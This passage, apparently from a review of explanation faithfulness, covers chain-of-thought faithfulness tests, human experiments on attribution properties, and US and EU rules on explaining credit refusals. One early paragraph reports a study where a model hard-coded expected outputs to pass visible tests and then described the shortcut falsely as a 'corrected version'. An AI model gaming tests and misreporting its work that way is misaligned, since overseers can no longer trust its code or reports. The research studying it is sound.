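Suppose also that the model would go back to "yes" if the text were deleted, even with the manager's opinion still in the prompt. The text is then necessary as well, yet it fails the hint test. Conversely, a text that cites the manager passes the hint test but is not necessary if the model would refuse the loan without any text.

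Checking for completeness in this sense reveals a hint that affected the answer without going through the written steps, as when the steps argue for "yes" and the answer is "no", but not a hint that influenced which steps the model wrote.

To check their measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The measures in the table ranked the two models the same way. Another measure of necessity, which compares a model's answers with and without access to the text, significantly favoured DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The check is weak evidence because it covers only two models. It also uses the hint test as the standard, although the loan text shows that the two definitions can give different results.

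They also used the idea in training. In one task, a model had to repair faulty code and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. With every training method, the model learned to hard-code the expected results, so it passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the chain of thought almost never revealed this. When only the chain-of-thought part of each response could directly affect the training update, the hard-coded table usually appeared in the text, but it was not always described honestly. In a printed example, the model writes that the code mishandles certain inputs, then presents the table as a "corrected version". That description is false, although anyone who reads the code can see the shortcut.

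Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look for shortcuts between the steps instead. They work out which earlier steps each step logically needs, and define unfaithfulness as the share of the model's reliance on earlier steps that falls on ones it doesn't need. They hold the prompt fixed throughout, so a hint in the prompt that influences every step won't necessarily raise the unfaithfulness score.

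### What human readers mark as unfaithful

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, asked two experts to label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. The experts were to judge whether each chain reflected how the model reached its answer, regardless of whether the reasoning was correct. Nobody can observe directly how a model reaches its answer, so they relied on eight signs in the text. The two most common, skipped steps (24%) and explanations that neglect the other options (20%), were both omissions.

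The experts looked for gaps in the argument, while the hint test checks whether the text leaves out a cause of the answer. A text can have either flaw without the other. Angdembay and colleagues show a text in which a model given a hint derives the suggested answer smoothly, with nothing to distinguish it from genuine reasoning. The loan text might fail both tests, because it also leaves out the steady salary.

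Some of the labels are debatable. One text traces the word "coma" to a Greek word for deep sleep and concludes that it was never an abbreviation. The experts marked it as overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, but it is hard to find any reversal in it. The experts agreed closely only after discussing their differences and discarding the cases they couldn't settle. In the released data, 69% of the unfaithful labels are on texts with wrong answers, so correctness may have influenced the experts despite their instructions.

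Angdembay and colleagues compared the experts' labels with a common measure of necessity, the average change in the answer's probability when a tester deletes one step. When they paired a text labelled faithful with one labelled unfaithful, the faithful text scored higher only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. They attribute this to a difference in ability: a model that can solve the problem can recover the answer after losing a step, while a model that is justifying a suggested answer can't. This ability to recover makes the faithful text look unnecessary, just as a backup component in a circuit can make the main component look unnecessary.

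They found the same reversal when they used labels from the hint test instead of the experts' labels, with 39% for one model and 25% for another. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because every text they counted as genuine came from a problem the model had already solved without a hint.

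## Which properties help people with which tasks?

Experts' judgments of an explanation can differ from its computed scores, whether the explanation is a written chain of reasoning or an attribution. Developers usually assume that an explanation with a better score will help someone predict a model's behavior, check the model or act on its decision. Testing that assumption requires experiments with people, which are slow and expensive. Very few of these experiments vary one property at a time.

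### Explanations built for one property

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, ran one of these few. Comparing LIME with SHAP shows which method did better but not why, because the two differ in many ways. Nofshin and colleagues instead constructed attributions to do well on chosen formulations:

- faithfulness: function matching over nearby inputs (for yes-or-no models, the share of those inputs on which the attributions predict a different answer from the model's)
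- robustness: the largest change in the explanation per unit of distance
- sparsity: the number of nonzero attributions

Researchers made four kinds of explanation: faithful, sparse, robust, and both sparse and robust. Each was as faithful as its other requirements allowed. In practice, each sparse explanation had two nonzero attributions, and the robust ones were the same for every input.

Nofshin and colleagues tried the explanations on simulated users before recruiting people. Each simulated user was a decision tree with at most two levels of questions, trained on ten examples to do a task with the help of the explanation. One version could add up all the attributions multiplied by their features. The other used only the two largest attributions, to represent someone short of time. The researchers ran 18 combinations of task, model and simulated user, and picked four with clear differences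 to test on people.

The human participants played doctors to extraterrestrials, so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew about medicine. An "alien researcher" supplied the attributions. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks. Each saw one kind of explanation, studied ten solved cases and answered 30 questions:

| Task | Prediction from the simulation | All participants | Better-scoring half of each group |
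|---|---|---|---|
| Audit: did the doctor use a forbidden trait? | Faithful is best | Faithful beat all three others | Same |
| What-if: will the risk score rise or fall if one measurement changes? | Robust is best | Robust beat only sparse | Robust beat all three others |
| Prediction: is the alien healthy or sick? | Faithful and sparse are equally good and beat the rest | Faithful beat only sparse and robust combined | Faithful beat both robust kinds, sparse beat neither |
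| Prediction under time pressure | Sparse is best | No clear differences | Sparse beat faithful |

Of the 17 differences the simulation predicted, 7 appeared among all participants and 13 appeared among the better-scoring halves. No difference was significant in the opposite direction.

Tadesse and colleagues cite the study by Nofshin and colleagues to support two general preferences: faithfulness over low complexity for auditing, and robustness over faithfulness for what-if reasoning. The audit result supports the first well, but the what-if result is weaker evidence for the second, because robust explanations beat faithful ones only among the better-scoring half of each group. The groups had a median of ten people, so each half had about five. Selecting the top half also makes scores within a group more alike, which makes chance differences between groups look more significant than they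 are. Nofshin and colleagues report p-values and plot individual scores but give no standardised effect sizes.

### Why a constant explanation won the what-if task

Each task used a different model, so the results reflect the models as well as the tasks. In the audit, the model often gave the forbidden trait a small weight, such as 0.05. The faithful explanation showed the model's exact weights, so participants only had to check whether the forbidden trait's weight was zero. A sparse explanation kept the two largest weights and set the rest to zero, which hid the violation. In the simulation, sparse explanations did as well as faithful ones in audits of a model that used only one feature at a time. The audit result therefore supports faithfulness over sparsity only when sparsity removes something the auditor is looking for.

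The model in the what-if task had a steady trend with small waves on top. One of its features contributes 20x + 5 sin(20x) to the output. At x = 0.157, the slope is −80, although the long-term trend is +20. Here is what each number predicts when the feature rises:

| Rise in the feature | Actual change in the output | Predicted from the slope | Predicted from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
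| 1 | +15.4 | −80 | +20 |

The waves can never move the output by more than 10, so the trend gives the right direction for any rise above half a unit. Nofshin and colleagues measured faithfulness on this model within a distance of 0.05, where the slope predicts the output better. But the sample question in their paper changes a measurement by 15, and for a change that large the "robust" explanation is also the more faithful one, as they acknowledge. The what-if result therefore partly reflects the same choice that arises in smoothing, between faithfulness to small changes and to large ones.

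A constant explanation gets a perfect score on every common robustness formula, so choosing another formula would not have changed the result. But the experiment can't show whether a moderately robust explanation would help. Part of the benefit may not have come from the content of the explanations. Several participants with robust explanations worked out good rules from the solved cases and ignored the attributions, perhaps because the numbers never changed.

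The prediction task tested sparsity most fairly, because its sparse and faithful explanations were almost equally faithful. Sparse explanations had an advantage only under time pressure, and only in the better-scoring halves. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether short explanations help people predict what a model will do, and Nofshin and colleagues suggest that differences in time pressure could be the reason.

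### Soundness and completeness for users

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues separately varied how much of the system an explanation covers (completeness) and how true each part of it is (soundness). Replacing a complicated calculation with a simple rule reduces soundness, while leaving out part of the calculation reduces completeness.

Researchers built a music recommender that found listeners with similar tastes, took artists from them, and then chose songs by a vote of 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a background in computer science each listened to up to eight recommended songs and said why they thought the system had chosen each one. The most sound explanations showed a sample of the real trees, and the least sound showed a single question about one feature, such as loudness. The most complete explanations added a diagram of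 the whole process, the system's confidence and more of the similar listeners.

Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's understanding by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. They had expected medium levels of both qualities to work best, but most of that group had low scores. Participants whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete had three of the top four scores. The two groups with only one of these qualities had different problems:

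- High completeness with low soundness gave the second-best average understanding, and participants found the explanations worth the effort. But this group included the three people who trusted their explanations least. One couldn't see why the system kept returning to loudness.
- High soundness with low completeness gave some of the worst understanding. People studied the complicated trees at length and still had many questions.

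The study suggests that coverage matters more than precision for understanding a system, at least if the explanation has to give up one of them. But each group had only four or five people, and Kulesza and colleagues present the work as qualitative. The kind of coverage also mattered. Half of the participants who referred to the process diagram described the process correctly, while only two people mentioned the confidence scores, once each. Adding true information helps if it answers a question the user is trying to work out.

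Participants didn't distinguish soundness from completeness. Their ratings of the two differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, so asking users whether an explanation leaves anything out is a poor way to find out.

### Length, repetition and new concepts

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan et al., 2018) points out that a longer explanation may prompt more careful thinking, whereas sparsity formulas treat shorter explanations as easier. The paper also cites a finding that overly detailed explanations from software that advises doctors increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short explanations or none avoided over-reliance but reduced trust.

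*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) continued the same group's research. Participants used explanations for three tasks: working out a system's response, verifying a suggested response, and deciding whether a change in the input would make a correct response wrong or a wrong one correct. Across the tasks and subject areas, newly defined concepts, or cognitive chunks, affected performance more than repeated terms did.

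Suppose a lender's rules mention "salary" in five places. A developer could shorten them by defining a "secured applicant" as someone with a salary or a guarantor and using that term throughout. The rules would have fewer conditions, but the reader would have one more concept to remember. The results of Lage and colleagues suggest that such a definition can make the rules harder to follow than the repetition did. They support counting concepts as well as conditions, but don't set a universal limit on either.

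### Predicting an image classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people who have seen heat maps from six existing attribution methods, one method per person, can predict what a classifier will do with new images. The experiments had 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and heat maps, then predicted its answers to seven new images without heat maps. Each round used different images. A comparison group did the same task without heat maps, and a control group saw maps of visually striking regions, made without using the classifier.

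There were three scenarios. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, another sorted leaves by details that few people would notice, and the third often confused two species of fox. The scores below are accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no heat maps, so 1 means no benefit:

| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
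| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient×input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The best method changed with the scenario. Grad-CAM was clearly the most useful for exposing the classifier's reliance on backgrounds. Plain gradients were almost useless for that task but tied for best on leaves. None of the methods helped with the foxes. SmoothGrad was the only method with a statistically significant benefit in both the background and leaf scenarios.

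Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by deletion and found a weak and possibly negative relation between a method's deletion score and its usefulness to people. This is a reason not to choose a method for users by its deletion score. Faithfulness may still be useful to them, since deletion is only one way to define it and deletion rankings depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels.

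Simplicity predicted usefulness slightly better. Colin and colleagues measured it by how far a standard image format could compress the heat map. Simpler maps were more useful for the images of huskies and wolves, but the result for leaves was inconclusive. Tadesse and colleagues cite the study as evidence that smoothness matters more than faithfulness for detecting bias. But Colin and colleagues never varied smoothness by itself, and Grad-CAM's broad regions may have worked only because a background is also a broad region.

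Their explanation for the failure on foxes is that a heat map shows which regions the classifier used but not which features it used within them. If the ears are highlighted for both species, a user still doesn't know which ear shape indicates which species. They also found that heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this. The explanation is plausible but not established, because the foxes differ from the other scenarios in many other ways. If it is right, making the attributions more faithful or sparser would not have helped.

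### Does a more correct explanation help?

Attribution methods differ in appearance and detail as well as in faithfulness, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled faithfulness directly. The researchers generated jagged curves of 200 points and added a peak or a valley to a stretch of 30 points. A simulated AI assigned curves with an added peak to class A and those with an added valley to class B. The random part of each curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heat map to find the added one.

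Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighted stretch so that it overlapped the right one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They randomly assigned 200 people to these levels. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more:

| Overlap | Average accuracy | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
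| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Compared with full overlap, accuracy fell by 0.76 standard deviations at 70% overlap and 0.87 at 55%, both fairly large effects. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Real explanation methods may well differ by about this much, so the study does not show whether choosing the slightly more faithful one makes any difference to users.

The averages fit a steady decline that stops at guessing about as well as they fit the threshold that Baer and colleagues infer from the levelling-off below 70% overlap, and the steady decline is the simpler explanation. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and accuracy at 70% overlap was only 4.4 points higher, so their finding that the last step lowered accuracy by less than ten points was almost certain in advance.

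Even when the heat map was perfect, with full overlap, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, and 11 of those 23 couldn't name the rule. The heat maps in this experiment showed people where to look but not what to look for, the limitation that Colin and colleagues suspected in the fox scenario.

People's opinions of an explanation are an even less reliable guide. With 55% overlap, 37% of participants said they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they predicted barely better than chance. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness.

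In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the model to change its answer. The ratings covered qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Seven automatic measures, including sparsity, generally correlated weakly with the ratings, and combining several measures did not reliably predict the ratings better. One measure was called completeness, in yet another sense of the word. It was the share of the most important features' SHAP values that belonged to features the explanation changed.

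This null result does not rule out weaker correlations, because with 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only those of about 0.5 or more. All the explanations came from one method, and their average ratings differed little, which left less variation for any formula to predict. Liedeker and colleagues also measured people's opinions of the explanations rather than their ability to use them.

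### Applicants and scientists

Arguments for matching properties to tasks often start from the harm that different mistakes cause. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant, who will act on the features an explanation lists, with a scientist looking for leads in a model of protein interactions. Wrongly listing a feature harms the applicant more than leaving one out, and the reverse is true for the scientist.

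Suppose the OR lender approves scores of at least 1.5. An applicant who has only a guarantor scores 1. If the explanation recommends finding a steady salary, the applicant may spend months on it and still score 1, because a salary adds nothing to the score of someone who already has a guarantor. An applicant who has only the bank history could get approved by adding either a salary or a guarantor, so an explanation that lists only the salary is incomplete but still leads to approval. For the scientist, a missing lead is worse than a false one, because an experiment can rule out a false lead but nobody will test a lead that isn't on the list.

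A small calculation shows how far apart the two can be. If F is the cost of a false positive, M the cost of an omission and p the probability that a feature matters, listing the feature is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M).

If acting on a useless feature is four times as bad for the applicant as missing a useful one, the list should include only features that are more than 80% likely to matter. If missing a useful feature is 50 times as bad for the scientist as testing a useless one, the list should include any feature that is more than 2% likely to matter. The same ranking of features would then give the scientist a much longer list than the applicant.

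Experiments support parts of this argument. In the audit task, omissions harmed people who had to find every use of a forbidden feature, and an auditor's needs resemble the scientist's. Kulesza and colleagues' results suggest that omissions also harm people trying to understand a whole system, though their study had far fewer participants.

The claims about what helps applicants rest mostly on argument. In the what-if task, sparse explanations did worse than robust ones, although Nofshin and colleagues had suggested that rejected applicants would prefer explanations with only the most influential factors. But participants in that task judged the effect of a change that someone else had chosen, whereas an applicant has to choose what to change. Baer and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two kinds of mistake, because shifting a highlighted stretch by nine points adds nine irrelevant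 points and omits nine relevant ones. A direct test would give some applicants a list with one useless feature added and others a list with one useful feature missing, let them decide what to change, and compare how many get the loan and how much effort they waste.

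## Can a legal duty to explain settle the choice?

Since 1976, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to tell people the principal reasons for turning down their application or making certain unfavourable changes to their existing credit. Such a decision is called an adverse action, and the letter explaining it is called an adverse action notice.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, the notices have two purposes. Lenders who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know where they fell short can improve their application or correct an error in their records. A notice serves neither purpose if its stated reasons aren't the real ones, so the law requires a faithful explanation. The law might also determine which definition of faithfulness a lender should use.

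### What a notice must contain

The Act's detailed rules are in Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency in charge of it, publishes the relevant rules and their official interpretation in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send its decision. If it refuses, the notice must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not specific enough. Several of the rules resemble properties that researchers want from explanations:

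| Property | Rule |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored |
| No false positives | If a scoring system made the decision, the reasons must relate only to factors it scored |
| No false negatives | The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason |
| Sparsity | There is no fixed number, but more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant |

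The reasons don't have to seem plausible to the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose a credit score they used and the key factors that lowered it. Listing those factors does not satisfy Regulation B, which requires the notice to explain the lender's decision rather than the score.

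The rules leave open what makes a reason "principal". The official interpretation describes two acceptable methods, which both look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Suppose a scorecard gives these points:

| Factor | This applicant | Average near the passing score | Average of all applicants |
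|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 25 | 28 |
| Debt | 20 | 30 | 40 |

The first method gives shortfalls of 15 for payment history and 10 for debt, so payment history is the main reason. The second gives 18 and 20, so debt is the main reason. Both methods comply with the regulation, as does any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either.

Both methods also assume that every factor has its own score, as on a traditional scorecard. If a model's output depends on combinations of factors, a factor may have no score of its own to compare, and the interpretation doesn't explain how to calculate one.

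### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to machine learning. In the first, from 2022, it confirmed that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons. In the second, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if its reasons don't accurately describe the decision.

The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The withdrawal covered 67 documents, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The agency now wants to issue guidance only if it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and it is also cutting back enforcement. It describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The agency did not withdraw Regulation B or its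 official interpretation.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself in April 2026. Its summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists three changes. The most important removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The other two concern credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and statements that discourage people from applying for credit. The changes took effect on 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency.

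None of this changes what a notice must contain. Intentional discrimination also remains banned, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is the kind that notices mainly discourage. A separate rule from May 2026 removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans, but that reporting duty is separate from the duty to give applicants reasons. Lenders therefore have the same obligation to applicants as before, but less official guidance on how to meet it when a complex model makes the decision.

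### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way to find the reasons for a model's decision. They worked at Wells Fargo, a large American bank, which later applied for a patent on the method. Their model predicts the probability p that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses anyone above a threshold. The procedure has five steps:

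1. Convert the probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the scale on which such models usually combine their inputs.
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Combine features that measure nearly the same thing into one factor.
4. Divide the difference between the two applicants' log-odds among the factors with the Shapley value, using the reference applicant as the baseline.
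5. Report the factors with the largest contributions.

Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated credit-card data with ten features. One refused applicant had an 86% predicted chance of default. When they treated each feature separately, the two largest contributions were the number of accounts at least 30 days late (31%) and the total amount past due (29%). A notice with two reasons would therefore have mentioned late payment twice and left out the applicant's short credit history (27%). After they combined the three features about late payment, that factor contributed 76% and credit history 30%, with small negative contributions from other factors. A notice with two reasons would then include both late payment and short credit history.

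They also argue that the model itself should behave sensibly. For example, its predicted risk should never fall when the number of late payments rises, because the resulting reasons would be hard to defend. The regulation does not require reasons to be plausible. Changing the model to make them plausible is safer than changing the explanation, since the notice then remains true.

### Who should the applicant be compared with?

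Shanklin and colleagues use this procedure to examine what can justify one formulation of faithfulness over another. They consider three kinds of grounds:

- explanatory grounds: the form of the explanation and the question it answers
- institutional grounds: the rules about what it must disclose
- normative grounds: the purposes that disclosure serves

They apply these to the choice of reference applicant and the choice of how to treat joint effects. Both belong to what they call the comparison, the set of altered inputs used to test an explanation.

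They find that all three grounds favour using someone near the approval threshold as the reference applicant. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. The first official method uses applicants at or just above the passing score. People who want to qualify next time need to know how they differ from someone who barely qualified.

The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference but doesn't require it. Nair and colleagues say that lenders commonly use values at or near the maximum for each feature, and suggest that medians or other percentiles may be more reasonable. They also consider the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, or the nearest one that the applicant could reach by changing only certain features. They have reservations about the nearest point because the model's boundary is an estimate, and because a different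 reference for every applicant is hard to explain to customers. The boundary may also move when the bank retrains the model, just as the rankings of features can change.

Their demonstration uses the 75th percentile of each feature, which gives a reference applicant with a default probability of only 1.6%. The threshold for refusal was 25%, and one refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%. In log-odds, the reference applicant is at −4.12, the threshold at −1.10 and the refused applicant at −0.88. The procedure therefore explains a difference of 3.24, although the applicant missed approval by only 0.22, or 7% of that difference. The other 93% is the gap between a barely acceptable applicant and the much stronger reference applicant.

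The institutional ground is weaker than the other two because the regulation supports a reference near the threshold but does not require one. The second official method compares the applicant with everyone who applied. If a model adds up points for each factor, the Shapley contributions exactly equal the shortfalls in the first official method when averaged over barely approved applicants, and those in the second when averaged over all applicants.

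Even near the threshold, many applicants could serve as the reference. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov tested the effect of this choice on simulated credit records in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026). They compared each refused applicant with 50 applicants who had just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the refused applicant. For 32% of refused applicants, switching from one group to the other changed the main reason for refusal. Replacing the fitted model with the simulation's true formula changed it for only 7%.

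One applicant was using 53% of their available credit and had recently fallen seriously behind on an account. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large:

| Factor | Contribution, random group | Contribution, similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Use of available credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| All other factors | −0.44 | 0.01 |

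On average, the random group used as much of their credit as the applicant did, but only 54% of them had any late payments. Everyone in the similar group had late payments, but they used only 27% of their credit on average. A notice giving two reasons would therefore list late payments and length of credit history in a comparison with the random group, and use of credit and late payments in a comparison with the similar group.

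The first official method is closer to the random group, because it averages over everyone near the passing score. But the comparison with similar applicants may be more useful to this person, who can pay down a balance but can't undo a genuine late payment. The law's purposes don't clearly favour either group, and Sudjianto and Burakov leave the choice to the lender's policy.

The contribution from credit history also shows a weakness in the rule that lenders need not explain how a factor counted. This applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, compared with an average of less than 7 years in the random group. By design, short histories in the simulation are less risky for people who use much of their credit, so the long history counted against the applicant. A notice giving "length of credit history" as a reason would be accurate, but most readers would assume the history was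 too short.

### How should a joint effect be shared?

The second choice arises when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each. A notice with two reasons therefore names late payments and inquiries instead. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

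Other formulations of faithfulness would choose a different notice. These are the possible pairs of reasons, leaving out those that merely swap credit history for credit use:

| Reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley contributions | Fall if both are corrected | Rise from these two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, credit use | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Inquiries, credit use | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
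| Credit history, credit use | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A notice's comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's output when both factors it names are corrected, and it is highest for late payments and credit use. The sufficiency gap depends on the rise in output from the two named factors alone, and it is smallest for late payments and inquiries. The sum of the two factors' Shapley values is halfway between this fall and rise, as it always is when factors interact only in pairs. Comprehensiveness includes the whole joint effect of a pair if the notice names either factor, sufficiency includes it only if the notice names both, and the Shapley value assigns half of it to each factor.

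The difference can decide whether the applicant succeeds next time. Suppose the applicant needs to lower their log-odds by 6 to qualify. Correcting both factors in the Shapley notice lowers the log-odds by 5.5, so the lender would refuse the applicant again. Correcting late payments and credit use lowers the log-odds by 7, which is enough.

Shanklin and colleagues also show that the Wells Fargo procedure implies a definition of faithfulness, because choosing the largest Shapley contributions for a notice of fixed length is equivalent to maximising a version of faithfulness correlation. To compute this correlation, the tester switches groups of factors to the reference applicant's values, then correlates the fall in log-odds with the share of the notice's reasons that fall in each group. With four factors, groups of one or three get twice the weight of groups of two. In the example, the correlation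 is 0.69 for a notice citing late payments and inquiries, 0.60 for late payments and credit use, and 0.43 for credit history and credit use.

This equivalence identifies what the procedure maximises, but not whether a lender should maximise it. On explanatory grounds, splitting the joint effect avoids counting the same 4 points in full for both factors. That supports the Shapley ranking only if a "principal reason" means a factor responsible for a large share of the difference between the applicants. The institutional rules don't require this meaning, since lenders don't have to report how much each factor contributed. The ban on omitting principal reasons doesn't settle the meaning either, because it applies only once a lender has worked out which reasons are principal. The normative grounds count against the ranking, because applicants benefit from learning which corrections would help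 them most.

One might therefore rank factors by how much the log-odds would fall if the applicant corrected each one alone, but this can give 0 to two factors that together account for the largest part of a refusal. Suppose the model instead adds 4 if either the credit history is short or the credit use is high, and this applicant has both problems. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place because of the other, so both factors get 0. The Shapley value gives them 2 each, as before, because it splits the 4 equally whether the lender uses an OR rule or an AND rule. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of disclosure are a reason to question the Shapley ranking, but do not supply a rule to replace it.

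A lender can sometimes avoid the problem. The official interpretation discourages only notices with more than four reasons, so this lender could name all four factors. For applicants with more than four problems, it could treat credit history and credit use as a single factor, which would contribute 4 in both versions of the example and rank first. Nair and colleagues already combine strongly correlated features, so this would extend their method to features that interact. The applicant would still need to know whether to correct one problem or both, but the law does not require the lender to say.

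### The European Union's AI Act

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers several kinds of high-risk system, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

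Unlike Regulation B, Article 86 requires lenders to describe what part a model played in the decision. But it narrows the choice of formulation less. It does not define "main elements", specify how many there should be or describe an acceptable method for finding them. A lender could plausibly offer Shapley contributions, a short list of factors or a statement of what would have led to approval. Article 86 also doesn't specify a comparison group, so the case for comparing the applicant with people near the approval threshold would have to rest on explanatory and normative grounds alone.
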